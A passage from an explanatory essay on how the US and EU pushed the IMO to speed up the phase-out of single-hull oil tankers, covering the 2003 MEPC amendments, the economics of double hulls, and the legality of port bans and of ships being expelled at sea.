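By acting on its own, the EU had a heavy-oil ban in force more than 17 months before the international one. Because of MARPOL's six-month waiting period, the MEPC could discuss the European plan in July 2003 but could not adopt it, and an amendment adopted in December would take at least another 16 months to enter into force.

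### The December session

The MEPC met in London from 1 to 4 December 2003. IMO's *Consideration and Adoption of Amendments to MARPOL 73/78*, the record of the debate, shows broad support for a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers and a ban on their carrying heavy oil. Delegates argued mostly about exceptions. Japan, which had offered a compromise text, supported the EU's proposals in principle but warned that an immediate ban would seriously harm some countries' heavy-oil trade.

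The committee quickly agreed on 2010 as the main final date for Categories 2 and 3, but had more trouble deciding how long after that a flag state could let a ship in good condition continue. The draft offered age limits of 20, 23 or 25 years. The delegates dropped 20 on the first day and could not choose between 23 and 25. The final text set the limit at 25 years.

Many delegates insisted that the definition of heavy fuel oil cover the cargoes of the Erika, the Prestige and the Nakhodka, a Russian tanker that broke up off Japan in 1997. The Nakhodka's oil was dense (959 kilograms per cubic metre), but its viscosity was 137, below the proposed threshold of 180. A rule that required an oil to be both dense and viscous would have excluded it. The committee therefore required only one or the other, as the EU regulation did.

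Heavy crude was harder to agree on, because some countries depended on trading it. Several delegations wanted to define it as crude denser than 945 kilograms per cubic metre. The committee kept the EU's threshold of 900 but allowed flag states to exempt ships carrying crude with a density between the two figures. A working group settled this and the other exemptions over two days, and the committee adopted the package by consensus on 4 December.

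According to IMO's *Decisions on Thursday, 4 December 2003*, Russia warned that the existing MARPOL rules would bind every party until the amendments took effect on 5 April 2005, and argued that until then nobody could refuse ships entry on other grounds. The EU had already been refusing ships on such grounds for six weeks. The committee also adopted a resolution inviting governments to apply the amendments early, but only to ships flying their own flags, so it did not support the EU's port ban.

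### What the EU did not get

The table compares the last year in which each category of single-hull tanker could trade. The dates in the two EU columns apply to EU ports and EU-registered ships. The rows for the three categories assume that the flag state granted no extension. The table leaves out Category 2 and 3 ships with a full double bottom or full double sides, which the 2001 and 2003 rules allowed to keep trading for longer.

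| | IMO rule of 1992 | Commission proposal, 2000 | IMO rule of 2001 | EU law of 2003 | IMO rule of 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 2012 | 2005 | 2007 | 2005 | 2005 |
| Category 2 | 2026 | 2010 | 2015 | 2010 | 2010 |
| Category 3 | Not covered | 2015 | 2015 | 2010 | 2010 |
| With a flag state's extension (Categories 2 and 3) | None | None | 2017 | None | 2015 |
| Ban on heavy oil in single hulls, 5,000 dwt and above | None | None | None | October 2003 | April 2005 |

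The EU got the main dates it wanted, but IMO's *Amendments To Regulation 13g, Addition Of New Regulation 13h* gave flag states wide discretion to depart from them. Flag states could let any Category 2 or 3 ship that passed the Condition Assessment Scheme continue until 2015 or the age of 25, whichever came first. EU law allowed this only for ships with a full double bottom or double sides. The IMO let flag states keep those ships trading until the age of 25 with no final date, so one delivered in July 1995 could trade until July 2020. EU negotiators failed to cap this at 2015 because the 2001 rule had already allowed it.

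The heavy-oil ban had more exceptions. Besides the exception for lighter kinds of heavy crude, flag states could exempt ships with a full double bottom or double sides, and small tankers in acceptable condition, until the ships were 25 years old. They could also exempt tankers that traded only in their own waters, or only in another country's waters if its government agreed. Some delegates complained that regional and domestic exemptions would defeat the purpose of a global rule. Japan accepted the final text but also worried that old single-hull ships could keep trading domestically while ships serving neighbouring countries needed double hulls.

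The new rules allowed any port state to turn away ships using most of the extensions. Italy, speaking for the 15 EU member states and the Commission, announced that member states would not let their own ships use the extensions and would close their ports to foreign ships that did. In the statement, printed with IMO's *Ship Recycling for the Smooth Implementation of the Amendments to Annex I* (2003), Italy nevertheless said the EU was satisfied with the outcome. Poland, Cyprus and Malta, which were to join the EU the following May, took the same position. Malta, which had a large shipping register, added that the change would "not be without pain" for it.

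In 2005 Liberia, another large register, and Japan told the IMO that they would let qualifying tankers operate until the extended deadline, according to Marine Link's *Implementation of MARPOL Regulations 13G and 13H* (2005). An old single-hull tanker could then lawfully carry oil between Asian ports several years after EU ports had closed to it.

Tanker owners reacted calmly to the decision. Intertanko said the IMO was the appropriate body for making shipping law, according to OGJ's *International Maritime Organization agrees to ban single-hull tankers by 2010* (2003).

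### One ship under five rules

Suppose the owner of a single-hull crude oil tanker wants to keep it trading as long as the law allows. The ship is 80,000 dwt and roughly 45,000 gross tons, and was delivered on 1 July 1979. It has no protected ballast tanks, so it belongs to Category 1.

Under OPA 90, the ship is in the largest size group, 30,000 gross tons and over. The US Code's *Tank vessel construction standards* (2016) sets a 23-year age limit for that group, starting in January 2000. The ship must leave American waters in July 2002, when it turns 23.

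IMO's *Amendments to the Annex of the Protocol of 1978* (1992) required tankers built to the older design rules to stop operating at age 25. A tanker could continue until age 30 if it had enough protected space or if its owner filled the tanks less. For example, a tanker that turned 25 in July 2004 could operate until July 2009 if its owner accepted the smaller cargo.

Under the IMO's 2001 rule, a Category 1 ship delivered in 1978, 1979 or 1980 must stop trading by its delivery anniversary in 2006. A ship delivered in July 1979 can therefore trade until July 2006, at age 27. From July 2004, the owner must either fill its tanks less or stop trading it, and it must pass the Condition Assessment Scheme to continue after July 2005. The EU's 2002 regulation sets the same 2006 deadline.

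Under the EU regulation of 2003, Category 1 ships delivered in 1980 or earlier had to stop on their delivery anniversary that year. A Category 1 ship delivered in July 1979 had already passed its anniversary when the regulation entered into force, so EU ports closed to it on 21 October 2003, when it was 24 years old.

Under the IMO's 2003 rule, Category 1 tankers delivered on or before 5 April 1982 had to stop trading worldwide on 5 April 2005. Flag states could grant extensions only to Category 2 and 3 tankers, so a Category 1 tanker that was 25 years old on that date could not keep trading.

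| Rule | Where it applies | Last date | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA 90 | US waters | July 2002 | 23 |
| IMO rule of 1992 | Worldwide | July 2004, or July 2009 with smaller cargoes | 25 or 30 |
| IMO rule of 2001 | Worldwide | July 2006, with smaller cargoes from July 2004 | 27 |
| EU regulation of 2003 | EU ports and EU-registered ships | 21 October 2003 | 24 |
| IMO rule of 2003 | Worldwide | 5 April 2005 | 25 |

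An owner who had expected to keep trading until 2009 lost three years to the IMO's amendment after the Erika spill and another 15 months to its amendment after the Prestige spill. An owner who had never planned to reduce the ship's cargo lost no trading time to either amendment, because the ship would have had to stop in July 2004 anyway. However, the EU regulation barred that ship from European ports eight months earlier.

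Younger ships lost more trading years under the two amendments. A single-hull tanker of the same size delivered in July 1990, with protected ballast tanks, could have traded until 2020 under the 1992 rule. The 2001 rule brought that forward to 2015, and the 2003 rule to 2010, when the ship would be only 20 years old. If its survey results were good and its flag state allowed it, the ship could keep trading until July 2015, but not to American or EU ports.

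## Why did the IMO follow?

No country or bloc can force the IMO to tighten a rule. The United States had one vote in 1992, like every other member. In 2003 the EU's 15 member states were a small minority, and several other members earned fees from registering the ships that the EU wanted to retire. Yet the MEPC adopted a double-hull rule sixteen months after the American proposal, and it later shortened the timetable twice under European pressure. Losing access to American or European ports hurt tanker owners badly, which gave the United States and the EU leverage over ships registered elsewhere. Governments and owners also feared that each large importer would write its own rules if the IMO did nothing.

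### What a closed port does to a tanker

A tanker owner has to use the same hull in every market, whereas a carmaker can fit different exhaust systems to cars sold in Europe and Africa. A ship that carries crude from the Persian Gulf to Rotterdam in March may go to Houston in June and Yokohama in September, and it will trade like that for about 25 years. An American rule about hulls therefore affects the owner's business in every ocean.

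Under the rule, a plain single-hull tanker ordered in 1991 could never berth in an American port. This mattered even to owners who never sailed to America, because tankers are resold. A buyer will pay less for a ship that can't enter a major importer's ports, since the next buyer may want to go there.

Existing tankers were harder to regulate, because an owner could move an old one from the American trade to another. The National Research Council noted that OPA 90 would gradually bar single-hull tankers from American trade but not necessarily push them out of other trades, while the IMO's rule would retire them everywhere. The largest could even keep serving America, because Congress had exempted ships that unloaded well offshore, either at a deepwater port or by lightering (pumping the cargo into other vessels at sea). Many of these tankers could also satisfy the IMO beyond the age of 25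 by carrying less oil. The Council thought the American age limit was "virtually nullified" for ships of 150,000 dwt and more that did both.

Port bans mainly influenced owners when they ordered new ships. A government that wanted the old ships gone needed help from flag states, and few flag states would act outside the IMO.

### How one market's rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel called one way that strict rules spread the "California effect." In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan (2002) describe a large, rich market adopting a strict standard that foreign firms have to meet to sell there. Once these firms have paid to adapt, they gain if their own government adopts the same standard, because they can make one product for all their customers and their domestic rivals have to catch up. The effect is most likely when the strict market is much bigger than the exporter's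 own, when its rules are much stricter, and when adapting costs little compared with the sales at stake.

Vogel and Kagan add another condition. The California effect works much better for rules about products than for rules about how firms make them. They quote the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive pollution controls, so a steel importer has no leverage over how it was made. Oil is similar, since a refinery cannot tell from a barrel of crude what kind of ship brought it. But a tanker, unlike a foreign furnace, has to come into port, where an inspector can check its hull.

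Statistical studies of other industries fit the same distinction between things that cross borders, such as cars, and things that don't, such as factories. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with developing countries tightening their emission standards when they export cars to stricter markets. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined how much industry in each American state spent on cutting pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994, and found that California's example played a minor role at best.

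The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the EU and called it the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) argues that market forces alone can turn an EU rule into a global one if five conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the tanker trade.

| Bradford's condition | What it means | In the tanker trade |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Firms cannot afford to give up the market | Strong: the United States and the EU both import oil on a huge scale |
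| Regulatory capacity | Officials can enforce the rule and shut out firms that break it | Strong: both already inspect foreign ships in port |
| Preference for strict rules | The jurisdiction wants the strictest standard | Present after a big spill, weaker before |
| Inelastic targets | The people or firms under the rule cannot move away from it | Strong for ports, weak for flags |
| Non-divisibility | A firm cannot keep one standard for one market and another elsewhere | True of a ship, less true of a fleet |

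Bradford gives a shipping company's choice of flag as an example of a regulatory target that can move. If the EU had set hull rules only for ships on European registers, owners could have registered elsewhere. A port rule applies to anyone bringing oil to European consumers, and those consumers do not move to avoid it.

The last condition holds only in part. An owner cannot split one ship between two standards, but an owner with twenty ships can send the double-hulled ones to Rotterdam and the single-hulled ones to Asia. Bradford notes that carmakers likewise build different models for different emission rules. She also observes that EU rules on recycling old cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers adapted. Similarly, a tanker owner with no European business could ignore a European rule, except for its effect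 on the ship's resale value.

The order of events also differs from Bradford's model, in which exporters first change their practices (de facto diffusion) and then press their governments to put the standard into law (de jure diffusion). Few tankers had double hulls when the IMO's MEPC voted to require them in March 1992, and the request came from a government rather than from exporters.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (1995), studied 13 American laws that restrict imports to make other countries conserve wildlife or other resources. She concluded that the laws were not simply protectionist. Regulation had put American firms at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, so they joined environmentalists in asking for everyone to bear the same burden. The title refers to the old story that preachers and illegal liquor sellers both wanted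 shops to stop selling alcohol on Sundays.

American tanker owners do not fit this pattern well, because foreign ships also had to meet the double-hull rule in American ports and could not carry cargo between those ports. European owners fit it better because the 2003 law covered EU-registered ships wherever they sailed. A Greek or Italian owner with an EU-registered tanker would have had to retire it, while a rival could keep a similar Liberian-registered tanker running between two Asian ports. A world rule would have forced the rival to retire its ship too, although Greek owners also wanted that rule to come late.

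The economist Scott Barrett's *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* separates treaties that only urge states to act for the common good from those that punish states that don't, and from a small group that coordinate what states do. Under a coordinating treaty, each state is better off doing what enough other states are doing. Barrett has used MARPOL's equipment rules as an example. As more ports require a piece of equipment, owners have more reason to install it, until the world switches to the new standard without anyone having to punish those who are slow to adopt it.

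Each time a large importer closed its ports to single-hull tankers, the remaining importers could expect more of them, and a greater risk of spills, off their own coasts. That gave those governments a reason to want a rule as well. Most environmental problems do not work this way. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes the opposite incentive in climate policy. If only some countries cut their emissions, carbon-intensive industries move to the others, whose emissions rise. Those countries gain factories, so they have less reason to join.

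A government that closed its ports to tankers still needed other countries to act. Beth Simmons, in a chapter that Vogel and Kagan summarise, studied rules against money laundering, which the big financial centres wanted and smaller ones had no reason to copy. Lax rules in the smaller centres harmed the big ones, so the big centres worked through international bodies to change those rules. Spain was in a similar position after the Prestige spill, because closing its ports could not stop tankers that were only passing its coast.

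### When does a double hull pay?

A simple calculation shows how much trade an owner must lose to a port closure before preferring a double hull. It uses the National Research Council's estimates that a double-hull tanker cost 9 to 17 percent more to build than a single-hull one and 5 to 13 percent more to operate and maintain. All other inputs are illustrative assumptions.

If capital makes up half of a tanker's lifetime cost and running it the other half, a double hull adds 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 9 = 11 percent to the total at the midpoints of the two ranges. If a single-hull tanker with every port open earns 100 a year and costs 100, a double-hull tanker earns the same 100 but costs 111, so it loses 11 a year.

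Now some ports ban single-hull ships. If the single-hull ship earned 20 of its 100 a year from those ports and cannot replace the cargoes, it loses 20, and the owner does better with the double hull. If it earned only 5 from them, it loses 5, and the owner keeps the single hull. The owner does equally well with either ship when 11 percent of the single-hull ship's earnings depend on those ports.

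But an owner who loses some cargoes will usually look for others. If the replacements pay 30 percent less, the ship loses only 30 percent of what it earned at the closed ports. The break-even share is then 11 ÷ 0.3, or about 37 percent. The table repeats this calculation for the low and high ends of the Council's cost ranges.

| What happens to the lost cargoes | Double hull costs 7% more | 11% more | 15% more |
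|---|---|---|---|
| The owner cannot replace them | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| The owner replaces them at rates 50% lower | 14% | 22% | 30% |
| The owner replaces them at rates 30% lower | 23% | 37% | 50% |
| The owner replaces them at rates 10% lower | 70% | Never pays | Never pays |

The bottom row shows that closing a port to single hulls puts little pressure on shipowners when they can find plenty of equally good business elsewhere. The calculation leaves out the fuel that an idle ship saves, the ship's resale value and any premium that charterers pay for a double hull. It also treats the fall in rates as fixed, but rates for single hulls would fall further as more ports closed and the displaced ships competed for the remaining cargoes.

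Barrett's tipping point appears as soon as a second importer acts. Suppose America and Europe each provide 25 of a ship's 100 in yearly earnings, and replacement cargoes pay 30 percent less. If only America closes its ports to single-hull ships, the owner of one loses 7.5 a year, less than the 11 a double hull would cost. If Europe does the same, the loss is 15, and the owner orders a double hull. Owners who switch then use double hulls to carry oil to every other country too, whatever those countries require.

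The cost to the public was small. The Council estimated that replacing the world's 3,000 or so single-hull tankers with double-hull ships, and running those for 20 years, would cost about $30 billion extra. That is around $10 million a ship, or 10 cents for each barrel carried. Shipping a barrel cost roughly $1, which was 5 to 10 percent of the delivered cost of the oil. A double-hull rule would therefore raise the price of delivered oil by 1 percent at most.

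The Council found that freight rates in the 1990s were too low to cover the full cost of building and running double-hull tankers, and it expected rates to rise as the industry changed over. Owners could pass the cost on to their customers if all of them had to buy double hulls, but if only some did, owners of old single hulls could undercut them. So if there had to be a rule, a worldwide one suited any owner who was planning to buy new ships.

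### Why owners and governments wanted one timetable

Shipping companies have long argued that only the IMO should regulate ships. Eric Martin, an editor at the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, notes that they have argued this about ship recycling, ballast water and sulphur emissions, among other subjects. Their reasons are practical. Differing national construction rules leave crews and operators unsure which standard applies and make voyages more expensive, according to the Utrecht University thesis chapter *Preventing Oil Pollution from Shipping*. The chapter adds that flag states are generally reluctant to impose costly standards on their own ships unless other flag states do the same.

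A patchwork of rules could divert even ships with no cargo for the countries that set them. In December 2003, the Geroi Sevastopolya, a 24-year-old Russian-flagged single-hull tanker, was carrying 55,000 tonnes of heavy oil from Ventspils in Latvia to Singapore. It had no cargo for Spain or any other EU country, but Spain was threatening to ban it, so it avoided the Strait of Gibraltar and went round the Cape of Good Hope, which added 14 days to the voyage.

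Worry about regional rules also shaped the talks after the Erika spill. Several governments and industry bodies, including Intertanko, lobbied the European Commission to take its single-hull phase-out plan to the IMO instead of relying on an EU law alone, and it agreed, according to Maritime Reporter's *INTERTANKO Calls For "Reasoned Solution" In Wake Of Single Hull Phase Out* (2000). France, Belgium and Germany submitted a slightly modified version. But the Commission did not withdraw its own proposal, and the magazine warned of "the danger of regional action" if the IMO failed to reach an acceptable agreement.

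Intertanko's council met in Oslo on 27 and 28 September 2000, a few days before the MEPC session. It accepted an early phase-out of single-hull tankers but disputed the dates. It wanted to spread the phase-out from 2010 to 2015, which generally matched the end of the American timetable. The owners said the French, Belgian and German plan would create sudden peaks in demand for new ships, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *INTERTANKO calls for practical scheduling for single hulled tanker phaseout*. They also supplied the IMO with data on the fleet.

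After the MEPC settled on the final dates of 2007 and 2015, Intertanko claimed some of the credit. It had discussed a revised scheme with the EU and supported it at the IMO. Marine Link's *Accelerated phase-out of single hull tankers and CAS* (2001) reported Intertanko's view that this scheme "effectively brought the European proposal in line with OPA 90". The final dates matched more closely than the age limits did. OPA 90 barred large tankers with plain single hulls from US waters at 23 years, while the IMO's 2001 timetable let most ships work for 26 to 30 years. Still, owners could now plan around one set of final dates for most of the world. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World* (2001) found that the new timetable "had few detractors".

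The EU did not turn away a single tanker under its proposed law between March 2000 and April 2001, but the prospect that it might was enough to make the IMO act. Barrett gives a similar example from trade. In 2003 the EU prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, because the United States had kept steel tariffs that broke world trade rules. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The EU's offers on climate had less influence. In 1992, and again in the talks on the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, it proposed deeper measures on condition that other rich countries matched them, and they refused. Refusing had no immediate consequence for them, whereas a shipowner shut out of a port would lose business straight away.

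The IMO also influenced the EU. The European Parliament based its amendments to the Commission's phase-out dates on the draft that the MEPC had approved in October 2000. The Commission accepted those amendments "in the interest of harmonisation", although it had proposed earlier dates. European governments feared a patchwork of rules too, since a tanker that Rotterdam turned away might still pass their coasts on its way elsewhere.

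Owners' groups still hold this view. INTERTANKO's *IMO global net zero framework (NZF) takes shape* calls for a global climate rule that regional ones can align with. In April 2026, half a year after governments postponed adopting that rule, the shipowners' association BIMCO published a statement in which the industry again backed the IMO as the global regulator. Owners who want a single rule will support a deal at the IMO when the alternative is several rules, but they have less reason to hurry when the alternative is no rule.

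### The spills, the old fleet and the customers

Each of the three changes to the world hull rules followed a shocking spill and unilateral action, or the threat of it. With only three cases, it is hard to say how much the American and European laws added to what the spills would have done alone. The Utrecht chapter attributes much of the change to the disasters, which provoked strong political reactions and prompted the main legal reforms.

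A spill by itself does not seem to have been enough to change the rules. The IMO did not require double hulls until fourteen years after the Amoco Cadiz spill of 1978, which was far larger than the one in Alaska. The Aegean Sea off Spain in 1992, the Braer off Shetland in 1993 and the Sea Empress off Wales in 1996 each spilled more than three times as much oil as the Erika, but the EU passed no phase-out law in response and the IMO did not change its retirement dates. Governments may have thought it too early to revise the 1992 rules when the Aegean Sea and the Braer were lost, but that explanation is weaker for the Sea Empress. A spill was probably necessary, though, because neither Congress nor the EU passed a hull law without one.

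The age of the fleet is another possible explanation. In spring 1992, more than half the world's tankers were over 16 years old, according to Maritime Reporter's *Oil Pollution Act Spurs World Oil Industry To Drop Substandard Tankers* (1992). Shipyards had built many tankers in the mid-1970s, and these would reach the end of their working lives around the turn of the century whatever the IMO did. The National Research Council expected that if owners kept behaving as they had, they would scrap many tankers before the 1992 rule's deadlines.

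The fleet was ageing, so the rule was cheap for many owners, which must have helped the MEPC to agree. The fleet's age explains much less about the later rules for younger ships. The two amendments cut the normal retirement age of a Category 2 tanker delivered in 1990 from 30 years to 20, and owners would not ordinarily scrap a sound ship that young.

Customers and insurers pushed in the same direction as the laws. At Intertanko's 1992 meeting in Genoa, owners discussed releasing the results of each ship's detailed five-yearly survey so that charterers could see the state of its steel. Lars Carlsson of the Swedish company Concordia Maritime suggested publishing the names of tankers that the mutual insurance clubs had refused to cover. Chevron officials thought a third of existing tankers were substandard. The National Research Council found that charterers and oil terminals had improved their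 inspections.

These pressures were partly connected to OPA 90. Maritime Reporter presents the proposals made in Genoa as a result of the law. Some major oil companies also left the tanker business in these years, largely to avoid liability but also for other economic reasons, and the National Research Council could not definitively trace that change to OPA 90. Even without the law, charterers and insurers might have demanded better ships after Exxon Valdez, but probably with less urgency.

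The National Research Council reported in 1998 that Japan and South Korea had taken their own steps to prevent or discourage older tankers from calling at their ports. This suggests that port closures in general, rather than American pressure alone, changed the market, because owners of old ships were also losing access to some of Asia's largest importers.

The share of double hulls in the fleet, the closest thing to a measure of the early effect, rose from 4 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 1994. The IMO's rule hardly applied yet, because its contract date fell three years after the American one and a tanker takes a year or more to build. By May 1992, Maritime Reporter had reported that Samsung had delivered a double-hull tanker to Conoco and that the Italian builder Fincantieri had 14 more under construction.

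The timing suggests that OPA 90 changed what owners ordered before the world rule applied to them. The rise in double hulls was the only change in the fleet that the National Research Council could attribute to the American and international rules. It did not separate the effects of the two, and some owners who ordered double hulls in 1992 must have done so because they knew the IMO's rule was coming. The timing also cannot show what would have happened without either rule. In 1994, nine in ten tankers still had no double hull, so the market was still far from replacing the fleet on its own.

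Even a few new ships could affect the politics. Urpelainen (2013), in *Promoting International Environmental Cooperation Through Unilateral Action*, argues that a country acting alone can set off technical change abroad, which alters what foreign governments want. Shipyards that had learned to build double hulls for the American trade could sell them to anyone, and nobody could easily claim the design was impractical.

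### Causing the rule, hastening it and shaping it

Saying that the IMO "followed" the United States and the EU can mean that they caused a global rule to exist, brought it about sooner, or determined its content, and the evidence is different for each.

Unilateral US action plausibly caused the IMO's 1992 rule, since the IMO had no double-hull requirement until the United States proposed one. But the United States might have made a similar proposal after Exxon Valdez without passing a law first, and other governments might have supported it. Martin is suitably cautious in TradeWinds, writing that the American decision not to wait "helped push the global fleet towards double hulls". By 2001, a double-hull rule already existed, and the EU only wanted earlier dates.

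The strongest evidence that Europe led the IMO to act is the ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers. No such global rule existed before the Prestige sank. Spain and then the EU closed their ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil before the IMO adopted its own ban, which took the EU's density threshold as its starting point.

The best-supported claim is that unilateral action *hastened* the rules. The MEPC moved its 2001 session forward to deal with proposals that had begun in Brussels. Marine Link reported that even the IMO's Secretary-General, in his protest against the EU's law, acknowledged that members had agreed to the special session of December 2003 to accommodate European concerns. They agreed before that law took effect, so the EU's proposals, and the expectation that it would act, did more to speed up the rules than the ban did.

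The amendments sped up the phase-out unevenly. For Category 1 tankers, the 2003 amendment brought retirement forward by about two years at most, because the last of them would have left service in 2007 anyway. Oil & Gas Journal's *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise* (2004) reports an estimate by Magnus Fyhr, an analyst at the investment bank Jeffries, that 29.6 million dwt, or 13 percent of the world's tankers, would leave service in 2005. Some of those ships would have been scrapped that year even without the amendment. The newest Category 2 ships lost about 15 years of service under the 2001 and 2003 amendments together, unless their flag states granted extensions.

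Unilateral action shaped the main dates in the IMO's rules, but it had much less influence on the exceptions. The United States got its double-hull requirement in 1992 but could not stop the IMO from also allowing the mid-deck design, which US law rejected. The EU got its main dates in 2003, but flag states could still let many ships trade for longer.

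## Was it lawful and fair to set rules for foreign ships?

On the usual reading of the law of the sea, the United States and the EU acted lawfully when they closed their ports to single-hull tankers. Spain, France and Portugal almost certainly acted unlawfully when they turned away passing tankers, because those ships were not bound for their ports.

Most of the relevant law is in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force in 1994. The EU joined it in 1998, alongside its member states. The United States has never joined, but governments outside the convention generally follow its rules on pollution from ships. The Utrecht chapter *Preventing Oil Pollution from Shipping* treats those rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

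### Where a state may insist on a double hull

The legal scholar Dobson (2020) explains in *Competing Climate Change Responses* that a unilateral act is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. A state may act alone unless a rule of international law restricts it, and at sea the restrictions grow with distance from the shore.

A state has the same authority in its ports as on land. Article 25(2) of the convention lets it take the steps needed to stop a ship bound for its ports from breaking the conditions of entry. Article 211(3) is written on the assumption that states, alone or in groups, will set conditions to prevent pollution. It requires them to publicise these conditions and report them to the IMO, but does not limit what the conditions contain.

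The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage there, meaning they may sail through as long as they do not threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The coastal state can make tankers keep to particular sea lanes and can limit discharges more strictly than the IMO does. But under Article 21(2), it cannot apply its own rules on design, construction, equipment or crewing to these ships unless the rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. A ship cannot change its hull at each border, so if countries set conflicting hull rules, no ship could lawfully pass through all their waters. An old hull does not end the right of innocent passage either, because under the convention pollution does so only if it is "wilful and serious".

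Beyond 12 miles, in the exclusive economic zone, the coastal state has even less power over passing ships.

| Where the foreign ship is | Can the state demand a double hull that the IMO does not? | What else can the state do? |
|---|---|---|
| In port, or on its way in | Yes | Refuse entry, inspect, detain |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 miles | No | Set sea lanes and limits on discharges |
| Strait used for international navigation | No | Apply traffic rules that the IMO has approved, but never suspend passage |
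| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 miles | No, except in ice-covered waters | Inspect a ship after a substantial illegal discharge, or step in after an accident |

A government that wants stricter hulls than the IMO requires can therefore regulate ships on its own register or ships that use its ports. Governments seldom choose the first option, because owners can avoid the rules by switching to another register. In *The European Union and International Maritime Law*, Ringbom (2016) counts more than 40 EU laws on maritime safety, of which only five apply solely to ships registered in member states. Port rules reach many more ships, since about a third of the world's shipping starts or ends its voyage in an EU port.

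Ringbom points out that port rules about a ship's structure disrupt trade more than any others but are also among the easiest to defend in law. A single-hull ship still has a single hull when it reaches the dock, so it breaks the rule where the port state has full authority. Turning the ship away is also easier to justify than letting it in and fining the owner, because ships have no general right to enter foreign ports.

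### The American and European port bans

The wording of Section 4115 of OPA 90 covers more than ships calling at US ports, but the same chapter of the US Code exempts foreign ships on innocent passage, so in practice the rule applied to tankers that came to load or unload. Regulation 1726/2003 applied to foreign ships only if they used EU ports, offshore terminals or anchorages.

Port states must still act in good faith, treat ships of all flags alike, and keep their rules in proportion to the risk. The Utrecht chapter concludes that the EU regulation met these standards because large amounts of oil moved along European coasts, the rules were directly connected to protecting those coasts, and the phase-out dates applied to European and foreign ships alike.

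The chapter found one weak point in the EU's ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers. The ban covered only voyages to and from EU ports, so a single-hull tanker on a European register could still carry heavy oil between two Asian ports, for example, until its retirement date. Critics could have called that discriminatory, because Europe was protecting its own coasts while its ships put others at risk. European companies had reportedly already stopped using single hulls for heavy oil, and the IMO's ban closed the gap in April 2005.

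Russia had argued at the IMO that MARPOL ruled out stricter port conditions until the amendments took effect. The Utrecht chapter rejects this argument because MARPOL mainly governs what flag states must require of their ships, and its Article 9(2) leaves the powers of coastal states to the law of the sea. Governments that joined MARPOL therefore kept the right to set conditions in their own ports. Russia's reading would also have made OPA 90 unlawful, and few governments seem to have believed that it was.

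Trade law may also require a country to try negotiating before it imposes its own rules. Ringbom cites a World Trade Organization dispute over an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, in which it mattered whether the United States had done so. By that standard, the EU was in a fairly good position in 2003, because its members had taken their plan to the IMO before the regulation took effect.

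### Ships turned away at sea

On 26 November 2002, a week after the Prestige sank, the leaders of Spain and France agreed on a much more aggressive policy, in which Portugal also took part. French President Jacques Chirac said that from the next day the authorities could inspect "vessels of a dubious character" and, if necessary, exclude them from the 200-mile zones, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Oil spill sparks stricter controls*.

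On 6 December Spain forced the Moskovisky Festival out of its waters, and Portugal also kept it out. The ship was a 15-year-old single-hull tanker taking heavy fuel oil to Gibraltar, and under the IMO's timetable a ship of that age could expect to trade for roughly another decade. France sent a warship to drive off another tanker, the Maltese-registered Enalios Titan. Malta objected, and Marc Bonello, the chairman of its maritime authority, said it would take up the Enalios Titan case with France, according to Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Malta upset with Spain, Portugal over tanker ban* (2002). A week later Spain issued its law closing its ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry, green groups blast EU tanker proposals* reported that the law would also "control and in certain cases restrict" access to the 200-mile zone for ships Spain considered an environmental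 risk.

On 12 December, four shipping organisations, including Intertanko and BIMCO, expressed sympathy for the people of Galicia but called the expulsions by Spain and France "blatantly illegal" (MarineLink, 2002). The Utrecht chapter largely agrees. The convention allows a coastal state to inspect a ship in the 200-mile zone only if there are clear grounds to believe that it has broken international pollution rules and caused a substantial discharge. To detain the ship, the state needs clear objective evidence and at least a threat of major damage. The tankers that Spain and France expelled had not spilled anything, and some met every IMO standard and had good inspection records.

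Good legal arguments on the other side are hard to find. The scholar Jon Van Dyke argued in 1996 that the traditional freedoms of navigation do not cover ultra-hazardous cargoes, but he was mainly concerned with nuclear material, and heavy fuel oil is an everyday cargo.

The three governments had a real grievance. A coastal state may intervene after an accident, so Spain could lawfully act once the Prestige was damaged and listing, but it could do almost nothing about the ship the day before.

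The EU's institutions never backed the expulsions. Transport ministers asked the Commission to look for ways, consistent with the law of the sea, to limit the passage of old tankers. The European Parliament suggested extending the heavy-oil ban to ships in transit. Neither idea entered Regulation 1726/2003. DW's *Row over Prestige Oil Spill Continues* noted that nothing could in principle stop an old tanker from passing through the English Channel.

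No court ever ruled on the expulsions. Spain was still threatening to turn ships away in December 2003, when the Geroi Sevastopolya went round Africa to avoid being expelled. By then the three governments, together with Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom, had also asked the IMO to make the waters off western Europe a specially protected area, closed to single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil. Other members doubted that such a ban was lawful, and the six countries dropped it. In 2004 the IMO approved the protected area but required these tankers only to report before entering. The worldwide ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers then took most of these ships out of that trade.

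Spain has since tested the same limits again. It now requires tankers to ask a Spanish port authority for permission before they anchor in its 200-mile zone, according to The Maritime Executive's *Spain Tries to Regulate Ship-to-Ship Tanker Transfers in Int'l Waters*. The rule is aimed at the ageing tankers that carry much of Russia's oil.

### Washington State and the "one voice" rule

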